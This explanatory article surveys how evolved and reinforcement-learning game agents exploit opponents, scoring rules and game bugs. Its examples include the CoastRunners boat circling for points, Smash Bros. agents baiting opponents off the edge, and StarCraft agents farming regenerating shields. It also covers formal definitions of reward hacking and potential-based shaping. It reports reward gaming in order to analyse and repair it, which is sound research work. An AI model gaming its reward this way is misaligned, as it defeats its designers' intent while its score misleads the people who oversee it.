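# Detecting when evolved and learned game-playing agents exploit their opponents or their scoring

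## Evolved and learned players, and what counts as an exploit

A game-playing agent, or player, is a program that chooses moves in a game. Programmers can write its rules by hand or use an automatic process that tries many ways of playing and keeps those that score well. Two families of such processes, evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, have produced players of checkers, Go, Atari video games and other games. Both favor ways of playing that score well, but an agent can sometimes raise its score without getting better at the task its designers intended. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. By 2020 the AI company DeepMind had a list of around 60 examples, according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020).

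### Two ways to produce a player

An evolutionary algorithm works much like selective breeding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from the field, reduces the process to replication, variation and selection. The program holds a population of candidate players, each stored as a string of data. It scores every candidate with a fitness function, drops the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. Nobody has to know how good walking works to evolve a robot that walks. The fitness might be the distance the robot covers before it falls, and the controllers that went farthest become the parents of the next generation.

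In a game, fitness usually comes from matches, so someone has to choose the opponents. *Evolutionary Computation and Games* (Lucas and Kendall, 2006) describes two options: a fixed set of opponents, or co-evolution, in which the evolving players play each other. If a fixed opponent is far too strong or far too weak, nearly all early candidates get the same result, and selection has no basis for choosing among them. The paper's remedy is a strong opponent that makes random moves just often enough to give the current candidates an even chance.

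Reinforcement learning typically improves a player by trial and error as it plays. The agent observes the game, makes a move, and occasionally receives a reward, a positive or negative number. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy (the agent's rule for choosing a move from what it observes) to increase reward over the long run. In chess, the reward can be +1 for a win. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers conventionally used the on-screen points as the reward in Atari games.

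Fitness and reward are two names for the output of a scoring function, the rule that turns a played game into the number used to select or train agents. Selection and training can reflect the designers' goals only through that number. Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel evolved the checkers program Blondie24 by letting candidates play one another. Lucas and Kendall report that the only information it received in training was whether it had won or lost, not the margin. A win through deep play therefore counted the same as a win through an opponent's blunder.

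### Two meanings of "evaluation function"

In writing about chess and checkers programs, "evaluation function" usually means a component inside the player. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the classic design, in which a search function looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function assigns each position a number for how good it is. Blondie24's evaluation function is a neural network with 5,046 adjustable weights.

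But people who evolve players also speak of evaluating a player, and then they mean the measure by which they judge it. For Blondie24, that measure was the record of wins and losses. This is the sense that matters for exploits, and from here on "scoring function" refers to it. A player with bad position estimates tends to lose, which lowers its score, but a bad scoring function can give a poor player a high score, so the problem doesn't show up in the score. Even players with no position estimates need a scoring function. Lucas and Kendall describe such players, called "action selectors", which take in the board and return a move directly.

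### Exploits and their targets

An exploit is a way of raising the score that does not depend on the ability the designers meant the score to measure. Outcome measures and behaviour inspection both provide evidence about whether a player has one. An outcome measure is any figure computed from the results of games alone, such as a score, a win rate or a count of levels completed. Behaviour inspection means examining the moves themselves, or whatever inside the agent produces them.

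A story in Lehman and colleagues' collection shows that a creature can score well without doing what its designer wanted. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored each one by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures improved on earlier jumps almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw tall poles with a heavy head that toppled over and swung their foot into the air instead of jumping.

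A game-playing agent can exploit its opponent, the scoring rule or the game program. It exploits an opponent when it wins through some habit of the particular player it faces. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues about agents that exploited a scoring rule. They were trained to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and earned reward for damage to enemy health or shields. One class of enemy, the Protoss, has shields that grow back, so the agents stopped finishing these enemies off and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again. An agent exploits the game program when it benefits from a programming fault, as evolved players of the Atari game Q\*bert did.

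One exploit can have more than one target. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, and one of them entered an evolved player. Lehman and colleagues recount that it won many games by placing a mark very far away. The other programs enlarged their stored board to include the new mark, ran out of memory, crashed, and forfeited. The exploit relied on a weakness in the opponents' memory handling, which had little to do with tic-tac-toe, and on a rule that counted a crash as a loss. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into flawed rewards and flawed environments, but concede that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environments define a task together. The sorting is still useful for finding repairs. The tournament organisers could have removed the exploit by either limiting the board or refusing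 to count crashes as wins.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, and both collections picked cases because they were surprising. The collections show that exploits occur in many laboratories and with many methods, but they can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur.

### Hard cases

The definition of an exploit depends heavily on the phrase "meant to measure", and some cases test that phrase. The best known involves a robot rather than a game. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury such as a broken leg, so they evolved many different gaits for it in simulation. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorted the gaits into cells by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest gait in each cell. One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The team expected it to stay empty,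 but the algorithm found a gait for it, and the video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

Lehman and colleagues list this under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", which seems fair, since the team wanted variety and walking on elbows is a different way to walk. But a caption in the same paper describes the cells as gaits that use the legs in different proportions, and the supposedly impossible cell as walking without using any legs. If foot contact was meant to measure leg use, the elbow-walker beat the measure, because it moves entirely by using its legs while the contact reading stays at zero. The robot, its speed and its sensor readings are the same on both accounts, which differ only in the purpose they give the measure.

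No speed figure could decide between them. The original study, *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), reports that after 20 million simulated trials the gaits in the filled cells averaged 0.22 metres per second, compared with 0.06 for random sampling. An average like this counts an elbow gait the same as any other gait.

Lehman and colleagues' collection also includes Karl Sims's virtual creatures. Sims scored them by average speed over the ground and hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, he got tall, rigid towers that fell over. Like the elbow-walker, the towers did exactly what the score rewarded, but the collection lists them under misspecified fitness functions. The difference is that Sims wanted locomotion and didn't think falling over counted.

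Beating a weak opponent raises the same difficulty. In poker, taking money from people who play badly is a large part of the skill. Lucas and Kendall describe Poki, a poker program from Jonathan Schaeffer's research group, which models each opponent and bets accordingly. Its designers assumed that players differ in style and that a good program must exploit this. A checkers player evolved against one fixed program might win every game with a trap that only this program falls into. That trap is an exploit if the designers wanted a strong checkers player, but a success if they only wanted to beat that program in a tournament.

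Real successes often fall somewhere in between. Meta built the agent Diplodocus for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk. Playing Germany, it put its early effort into fleets and left its western border thinly defended. The expert player Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that this worked extremely well, because most people playing France assumed that a naval Germany was harmless and did not attack. Dharna and colleagues count the strategy as a superhuman achievement, but it also depends on a neighbour's misjudgement.

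The poker program Libratus, which beat leading professionals in 2017, made bets many times the size of the pot, which its human opponents rarely did and struggled to answer. According to Noam Brown, who led its development, such bets have since become much more common in high-stakes games, and they work when a player makes them with the right balance of strong and weak hands. This suggests that the bets succeeded at least partly because they are sound poker strategy, and not just because of those opponents' habits.

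Krakovna and colleagues say explicitly that what counts as an exploit depends on the purpose. In their example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block upside down. This is good news for someone testing whether the learning algorithm can find a way to get the reward, but a failure for someone who wants stacked blocks. They place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and write that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

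That goes slightly too far, because once the designers have said that they want stacked blocks, flipping one instead is clearly an exploit. But designers rarely state their purpose in full before a surprise forces them to. Until they do, watching the agent won't settle whether its behavior is an exploit. A video can show that the robot is on its elbows, but the people who set the task must decide whether that is allowed.

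### A formal definition, and its gaps

One way to make this precise is to write the purpose down as a scoring function of its own. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, do so. They compare a true reward function, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is what the agent trains on. Each policy $\pi$ has an expected return $J(\pi)$, the total reward that it collects on average, with later rewards discounted. Write $J_1$ for the true return and $J_2$ for the proxy return. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

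$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, a switch from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true return.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. The proxy gives 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
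| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

A learning process that gives up the bedroom and kitchen for the attic gains a point on the proxy while the owner loses one.

Suppose instead that the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. This proxy is safe among policies that always clean the same rooms, because a policy that scores higher on the proxy leads by at least one room, and counting the kitchen can at most bring the other policy level. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing returns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that cleans only the kitchen returns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks it lower even though it is better.

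Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same value. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Small changes in a policy's probabilities slightly shift these frequencies, so if the weights really disagree, some change raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help. However, safe and non-trivial proxies do exist for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, such as the robot's fixed cleaning plans.

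This result means that the label "hackable" fits almost every scoring function anyone would use, so it does little to separate good ones from bad. Skalse and colleagues say the definition is arguably too strict. It is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true objective. They note that such behaviour is unlikely to arise by chance, since a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not stumble on a solution to climate change. The definition ignores the size of the loss. A hackable proxy is also "far from a guarantee of hacking", because the definition describes a pair of reward functions and does not establish whether any particular player has found a way to exploit the difference between them.

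Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, try to give a more practical definition of hacking. They start from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving, and require the proxy and the true reward to correlate in the situations that policy encounters. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true return below what the base policy achieved. The correlation requirement rules out proxies unrelated to the true reward, and the base policy's return supplies a threshold. But the definition is lenient, because a player that collects most of its points through a loophole doesn't count as hacking if it still does slightly better than the base policy at the real task.

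Both definitions require the true reward function as an input, and in the hard cases people disagree about what that function is. For example, whether the robot's elbow-walking counts as an exploit depends on which reward function is taken as the true one.

Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking can miss exploits of an opponent, because it compares two reward functions within one environment, and a fixed opponent is part of that environment. If the designers want wins and reward wins, the proxy and true rewards are the same function, so the pair is unhackable by definition, even though the agent may have learned only how to beat the one player it trained against.

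## How players learn to exploit predictable opponents

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program throws rock in half its games, paper in a quarter and scissors in a quarter. A win is worth 1 point, a loss costs 1, and a tie counts 0. Against this program, a player that always throws paper earns on average

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.25$$

points a game. Always throwing rock earns 0, and always throwing scissors earns −0.25. A player that mixes its throws earns the weighted average of these three numbers, so an even mix earns 0. A learner that meets only this program will therefore drift towards throwing paper every time. Yet "always paper" loses every game to "always scissors", while the even mix breaks even on average against any opponent.

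"Always paper" is the best response to the rock-heavy program, meaning the policy that scores highest against it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give the general definition. If $u(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ is what a player using strategy $\sigma_1$ wins on average from an opponent using $\sigma_2$, then

$$BR(\sigma_2) = \arg\max_{\sigma_1} u(\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

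This formula includes only one opponent, as does the score of an agent that trains against a fixed opponent. General skill raises that score only if it wins more points from that opponent, and a narrow trick that wins as many points raises it just as much. The even mix is an equilibrium strategy, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by changing. Its exploitability, the most that any opponent can win from it on average, is 0. "Always paper" has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible in this game, but gets the better training score.

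### Evolved players against fixed opponents

Robert Axelrod's experiments with the prisoner's dilemma are an early example. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earns each 3 points, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Before these experiments, Axelrod held two computer tournaments of the repeated game, and a simple rule called TIT FOR TAT won both. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

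Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked whether evolution could match Tit for Tat. He scored candidates against eight of the 62 entries from the second tournament. Rules' scores against these eight explained 98% of the variance in their tournament scores. Each candidate was a 70-letter string that specified its move after every possible three-round history. In each of 40 runs, a population of 20 candidates played 151-move games against the eight entries for 50 generations.

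Most runs produced players very close to TIT FOR TAT. In 11 of the 40, the median player scored at least 450, compared with 428 for TIT FOR TAT. These players defected on the first move and sometimes on the second, and used the reply to work out which opponent they were facing. They then exploited one of the eight representatives and established cooperation with most of the others, though they cooperated somewhat less with two. None of the rules that people had submitted could do this.

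Axelrod declined to call these players better than TIT FOR TAT. He thought them "probably not very robust in other environments", and noted that if the mix of opponents could change, the exploited representative would dwindle, and the advantage would disappear with it. The 98% figure doesn't resolve this concern, because it describes rules that people wrote for the tournament, and nobody had selected those rules for their scores against the eight. Once evolution selects on those scores, a candidate can score higher against the eight without scoring higher against the other entries.

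The other 29 runs could have exploited the same weakness but did not. Axelrod explains that a population which has settled on TIT FOR TAT's habits scores much worse if it tries defecting on the first move, unless it can already make use of the reply. Training against a fixed opponent therefore tends towards a best response but may stop well short of it, so a run that finds no exploit is weak evidence that the opponent has no weakness.

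Most computer opponents in commercial games follow scripts, and human players learn to beat them by exploiting flaws in the scripts. In *Evolving Improved Opponent Intelligence*, Spronck, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Postma proposed using evolution to train better opponents and to find the flaws before players do. They tested this on a duel between two spaceships in PicoVerse, a strategy game for handheld computers. The scripted ship charged at its enemy and fired, but turned to flee whenever its hull was in relatively worse condition than its enemy's. A neural network steered the other ship. The team evolved populations of 200 networks for 50 generations and scored each network on 50 duels with the scripted ship.

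The score compared the condition of the two ships' hulls, with 0.5 for an even result. The best network scored 0.579, winning 42% of its duels, losing 28% and drawing the rest. By watching the duels, the researchers found what they call a considerable hole in the opponent's script. The script compared hulls without allowing for whose turn it was, so a single early hit could make the scripted ship flee from an enemy no stronger than itself. In evenly matched duels, the evolved ship manoeuvred to shoot first. The lasers fired only forwards, so the fleeing ship could not shoot back, and its script did not turn it round while the pursuer's hull was in better condition.

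The 42% win rate doesn't reveal the hole in the script. The paper doesn't report how many of the wins depended on it, and the evolved ship also had ordinary good habits, such as swerving to avoid a collision in which it would have lost its speed. The exploit is the experiment's most useful result for developers who want to repair the script, but the wins would need closer examination before they could support a claim that the network had become a good pilot.

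In *Evolution of Human-Competitive Agents in Modern Computer Games*, Priesterjahn, Kramer and colleagues evolved agents to fight the computer-controlled player, or bot, that comes with the shooting game Quake III. Each agent had a list of rules, typically 100, that paired a rough map of its surroundings with a command such as "run forward". Ten times a second, the agent carried out the command whose map best matched its current surroundings. Fitness was damage dealt minus damage taken in one minute. In the early generations, agents also got a bonus for damage dealt, because without it some learned to run away. The researchers valued the bot because it "plays the same way all the time", which made the scores less noisy, but this regularity also makes an opponent easier to exploit.

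The best agents overtook the bot within seven generations. The strongest dealt 3,400 points more damage in a minute than it took, with a weapon that could deal at most about 6,000. Three of its 100 rules accounted for about 80% of its transitions between rules. The evidence is mixed on whether the agents had learned a trick that works only on this bot. The researchers played against the agents and found them difficult opponents. They also point out that a single rule is enough to make an agent circle its opponent, a tactic that good human players also use. Training against a fixed opponent can produce general skill when the tactic that beats it also beats others.

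### The same reward from different play

In the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, players try to knock each other off a platform. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents against the game's built-in opponent at its highest difficulty. An agent gained a point for a knockout and lost one for being knocked out, with smaller gains and losses for damage dealt and taken. They compared two standard learning methods. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action and favours the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic learning directly adjusts the probability of each action, raising it when the action turns out better than expected.

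Both methods beat the built-in opponent, and within a day they reached similar average rewards, but their agents played very differently. The actor-critic agents attacked and counter-attacked much as people do. The Q-learning agents consistently found a way to make the opponent kill itself. They moved to the edge of the platform and let the opponent begin a two-part attack. The first blow landed and slightly reduced the agent's reward, but the second missed and carried the opponent over the edge.

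The second strategy is an obvious exploit, but the first didn't show general skill either. Firoiu and colleagues write that none of these agents would have challenged even a low-level competitive human player. They attribute this to the training opponent, which follows one specific strategy unlike that of experienced players. The actor-critic agents had learned to answer that strategy with moves that happened to look sensible. Strange behaviour is a useful warning sign, but an agent that looks normal may still be closely fitted to its training opponent.

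### When the opponents learn too

The obvious remedy is to replace the fixed opponent with one that changes. Coevolution and self-play, in which an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, both do this. They make simple exploits less durable, since a strategy like always playing paper wins only until enough of the other players switch to scissors.

Axelrod also did ten runs in which his candidates played each other instead of the eight representatives, so they had no fixed opponents to specialise against. Cooperation collapsed at first, because defecting scored better against opponents that did not respond to how they were treated. After ten or twenty generations, players that returned cooperation but resisted exploitation began to spread, and average scores recovered.

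Firoiu and colleagues also got much better results from self-play than from training against the built-in opponent. They used an actor-critic method because Q-learning worked poorly against opponents that were also learning. After two weeks of training against old versions of itself, their agent played at two major tournaments and scored more knockouts than it suffered against each of ten ranked players. Its reaction time of 33 milliseconds gave it a large advantage over people, who need more than 200.

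One player nonetheless beat it by crouching at the edge of the platform. The agent did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. The researchers suspect that it had never met this tactic, since it had trained only against old copies of itself. Self-play had replaced the built-in opponent's habits with those of the old copies, so the agent's training lacked anything those copies never did. The team then trained six networks, each playing a different character, against one another. These did not show the odd behaviour, and later networks trained against the six found no easy way to beat them. Firoiu and colleagues "tentatively" call the weakness resolved. The test supports little more than that, because a person might still find a trick that the later networks missed.

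Priesterjahn and colleagues also used coevolution, evolving two populations against each other for 200 generations and then testing the survivors against the Quake III bot. These agents did about as well as the bot, and some beat it by up to 1,000 points. The best agent trained against the bot beat it by 3,400. Part of that gap may be specialisation, since that agent's group had practised on the opponent used in the test. Or coevolution may be slower, as the researchers think, and produce weaker fighters. Matches between the two groups would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper reports none.

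Coevolving populations can also go round in circles. Rock-paper-scissors is enough to show how. In a population where fractions $r$, $p$ and $s$ of the players always throw rock, paper and scissors, the average score of each type against a random member is

$$\text{rock: } s - p, \qquad \text{paper: } r - s, \qquad \text{scissors: } p - r.$$

If half the players throw rock and the rest split evenly between paper and scissors, paper averages 0.25 points per game and spreads. When paper reaches 60% and the other two are at 20% each, scissors averages 0.4 and rock averages -0.4. Scissors players then multiply until rock's average score is positive again, and the population can end up roughly where it began. At every stage the newcomers beat the players they replace, so comparing each generation only with the one before will show apparent steady progress. The population's average score doesn't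 reveal the cycle either, because every point won is a point lost by another member and the average is always 0.

Keeping earlier players in the pool of opponents helps prevent such cycles. If the pool has equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, no throw scores more than 0 on average, so nothing pushes the population towards one of them. But a pool can protect only against habits that some member had. The crouching player, for example, beat an agent that had trained against its own past versions.

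Something similar can happen among people. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), which describes another Diplomacy agent, notes that other players might copy a very strong agent's style. As the style spreads, learning to beat it becomes worthwhile.

An agent can also exploit the way its opponent learns. Dharna and colleagues describe LOLA, a 2018 method in which each agent models how its own moves will change the other's next policy update. In a repeated game, LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat on their own. Trying to influence each other's learning led them to reciprocate, so this kind of exploitation doesn't always produce a narrow trick.

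### Finding the pattern during the game

In most of these cases, training built the exploit into the policy, and the agent would keep using it whether or not it still worked. A player can also discover an opponent's habit during a match. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in large language models in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. In late 2025 they had four models from Google and OpenAI play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, and compared the results with those of 411 people who had played the same bots in an earlier study.

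Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. One threw whatever would beat the player's previous throw, so a player who had just thrown rock should expect paper and throw scissors. The other eight bots adapted by tracking the player's patterns, predicting the next throw and playing to beat it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than the human players against the fixed-rule bots, mostly because they learned faster. The humans eventually reached a similar win rate. All players did little better than chance against the most complex of these bots. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, did worse than the humans, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

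To describe how the players differed, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a tool in which a language model repeatedly revises short programs and an evolutionary procedure keeps the ones that score well. AlphaEvolve did not play the game here. Its programs had to predict the recorded throws while staying simple enough to read. All the resulting programs kept some record of the opponent, but the records differed in size:

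| Player | What the fitted program records about the opponent |
|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often it makes each throw |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each throw follows its previous throw |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each throw follows its previous two throws |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger records explain the higher win rates. They present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data and don't claim the models work this way internally.

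Unlike in the earlier cases, the score in this study was meant to measure exploitation. An even mix of throws wins a third of its rounds on average against any opponent, and a player can do consistently better only by using a pattern in the opponent's throws. The design also made it easy to look for patterns, because every bot had one and the prompt told the models to consider the opponent's strategy. The results are good evidence that the stronger models can find such patterns when asked, but weaker evidence that they would look for them unprompted.

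This kind of play is risky against adaptive bots. All the fitted programs treat the opponent as if it weren't modelling them in return. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would have. The other three models did only slightly better than random.

### Exploitation as a goal

Designers of poker programs such as Poki want them to exploit weak opponents. An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it wins less than is possible against anyone who plays badly. The best response to a bad player, however, can be a terrible strategy against other players.

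In a two-player form of Texas Hold'em, Johanson and colleagues observed seven poker programs, typically for five million hands each. They modelled each program from the frequencies of its choices and computed a best response to each model. They counted winnings in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand, a scale on which a player that folds every hand loses 750. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from it but lost 620 to CFR5, a program close to equilibrium. The best responses to the other six programs all lost even to A60.

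Even small differences between opponents mattered. The programs S1239 and S1399 differed only in how long the method that produced them had run. The best response to S1239 won 106 against it, while the best response to S1399 won only 75 against S1239.

Their alternative, the restricted Nash response, uses a probability $p$ to set how far the player trusts the model. The player computes an equilibrium of a modified game in which a hidden coin flip decides, before each hand, how the opponent will play. With probability $p$ the opponent must follow the model, and otherwise it may do whatever hurts the player most. At $p = 1$ the resulting strategy is a best response to the model, and at $p = 0$ it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy. Johanson and colleagues prove that for any $p$ above 0, this strategy wins as much from the modelled opponent as any strategy with the same limit on its worst-case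 loss.

The rock-heavy program from the start of this section is simple enough to work through by hand. For each mix of throws, the player multiplies its average score against the model by $p$, multiplies its average score against the opponent most damaging to that mix by $1 - p$, and adds the two. It then chooses the mix with the highest total.

| Trust in the model, $p$ | Best mix | Average against the rock-heavy program | Average against the most damaging opponent |
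|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy earns two thirds of the possible winnings with a third of the risk. By sometimes playing rock, the player can beat scissors, which would beat "always paper" every time.

The poker results follow the same pattern. Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ so that no opponent could win much more than 100 millibets a hand from any of the strategies, measured in a simplified version of the game. The restricted response to A60 won 582 from A60, far less than 2,170 but well above the 93 that CFR5 won, and it lost only 45 to CFR5. The gap between the two sibling programs nearly vanished, with the restricted response to S1399 winning 105 from S1239 and the one computed for S1239 winning 111.

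The team also built adaptive players that chose among four stored counter-strategies during a match, and tested them against two competition programs that none of the strategies had been designed to beat. The adaptive player that stored restricted responses won more from these programs than CFR5 did, while the one that stored plain best responses did poorly. Some weaknesses are evidently common to many poker programs, and the ability to exploit them carries over to new opponents.

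*AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker agent that uses the history of many hands to identify how its opponent plays. The agent made significant gains against several types of weak player and stayed competitive against equilibrium strategies, but the researchers had written the weak players' policies by hand.

Exploitation confounds measurements of general skill because it raises the score for a different reason. If the test were winnings against A60, the best response to A60 would look 23 times as good as CFR5, but CFR5 wins 620 millibets a hand when the two play each other.

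## How players exploit the scoring rule and the game program

An agent can score well without the intended skill even when no opponent plays badly, because the scoring rule itself may reward the wrong thing. The standard example is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei write that the team assumed the points would reflect the race anyway, and so included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

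The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It drove round the lagoon in a large circle, timing its laps to hit the targets just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than any boat could score by completing the course normally. The learning algorithm therefore worked correctly, if points are the only measure of success.

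### Why a bigger prize doesn't help

Suppose, for illustration, that a boat earns 100 points for finishing, which ends the game, and 10 points for each hit on a target in the lagoon, which it can hit once every 5 steps. If an episode lasts at most 200 steps, a boat that circles the whole time hits the target 40 times and earns 400 points, while a boat that goes straight to the finish earns 100.

A bigger prize for finishing may not stop the boat from circling. If the finish is 60 steps from the lagoon where the boat starts, the boat has a third plan, which is to circle for 140 steps, collect 280 points, and still cross the line on the last step.

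| Plan | Prize of 100 | Prize of 500 | Prize of 100, minus 3 points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 100 | 500 | −80 |
| Circle for 140 steps, then finish | 380 | 780 | −220 |
| Circle for all 200 steps | 400 | 400 | −200 |

With the bigger prize, the boat crosses the finish line, but as late as possible. Circling first adds 280 points whatever the prize is, so no prize makes the direct race the best plan. A large enough penalty for each step does make it the best plan. With a prize of 100, the penalty has to exceed about 2.14 points, slightly more than the 2 points per step that the boat earns in the lagoon. The designers would need to know about the lagoon to choose that figure. They could set a much larger penalty to be safe, but then any quick end to the episode becomes attractive, including a crash if crashing ends it.

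OpenAI proposed having agents learn a game's purpose from people instead of from points. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish, or people could rate some of its runs. OpenAI also suggested training an agent on many racing games so that it infers that finishing usually matters, but acknowledged that such inferences could be wrong too. An agent that has only met small penalties for leaving the road might conclude that leaving it never matters much.

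### Reward shaping and its loops

If only finishing earns a reward, an untrained agent that moves at random may never earn one, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

These extra rewards can create a loop for the agent to exploit where the original task had none. In the late 1990s, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received a bonus for progress towards it. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus again and again. If an agent earns 1 point for each metre it moves nearer to the goal and loses none for riding away, a loop that goes 20 metres closer and 20 metres back earns 20 points every lap.

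The fix for the bicycle is to charge for riding away at the same rate, so that the lap pays 20 − 20 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ of the game a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says roughly how promising that state is. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward, the bonus

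$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, and the bonuses along a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

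The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so the total is a telescoping sum, equal to the last state's potential minus the first's. On a closed loop these are the same state, so the total is zero. For the bicycle, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding from 100 metres away to 80 metres then earns 20 points, and riding back out to 100 loses them.

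When $\gamma$ is below 1, the bonuses around a loop no longer sum to exactly zero, but they still don't change which policy is best. The discounted bonuses along a path add up to $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as the path gets longer, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount. In games that end, all final states need the same potential, usually zero. Otherwise an agent could gain from where it is when the game ends.

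Ng and colleagues also prove that a bonus of any other form may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the game. They trace several well-known shaping failures to such bonuses, and show how to build potentials from distances or subgoals.

The target's reward in the invented boat race fails their test because no choice of $\Phi$ can produce it. Every 5 steps, the boat and the target return to the same positions, and the boat has gained 10 points. At $\gamma = 1$, a difference of potentials would sum to zero over that loop.

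### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that shaping won't change the best policy. It doesn't guarantee that the best policy was any good to begin with.

Published accounts of CoastRunners differ on whether the targets were a shaping reward or part of the game's own score, and potential-based shaping could have helped only in the first case. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind call the targets a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. If so, there was a sound underlying reward for finishing, and replacing the targets with differences of potential would have made racing the best policy again. But according to OpenAI, the points for targets were the game's own score, which the researchers had simply adopted. Both accounts may be right in a way, since whoever placed the targets along the route may well have meant them to guide players round it. Even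 so, the agent's base score included the targets, and the shaping theorem takes the base score as given.

In the invented race, a well-formed bonus would add the same constant to the scores of 100, 380 and 400. Circling would still score highest, so the guarantee would preserve the exploit. The only fix is to change the base score, and the theorem can't be used to tell when that is necessary.

It also concerns the best policy, which an agent may not reach with limited training. A well-chosen potential can greatly speed up learning, while a badly chosen one can misdirect the agent for a long time, even though the best policy is unchanged.

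### Which algorithm falls into which trap

Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, studied the gap between the best policy and the one an agent follows. They built small arcade games whose rewards lead agents away from the highest total, and ran 36 agents from past game-playing competitions on them. Most of these agents were planners, which had not trained on the games but could try out moves in a simulator, called a forward model, before making one.

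An agent caught in one of these traps scores fewer points than it could have, unlike the boat in the CoastRunners lagoon, which gained extra points there. The traps show how much the outcome depends on the algorithm as well as on the reward.

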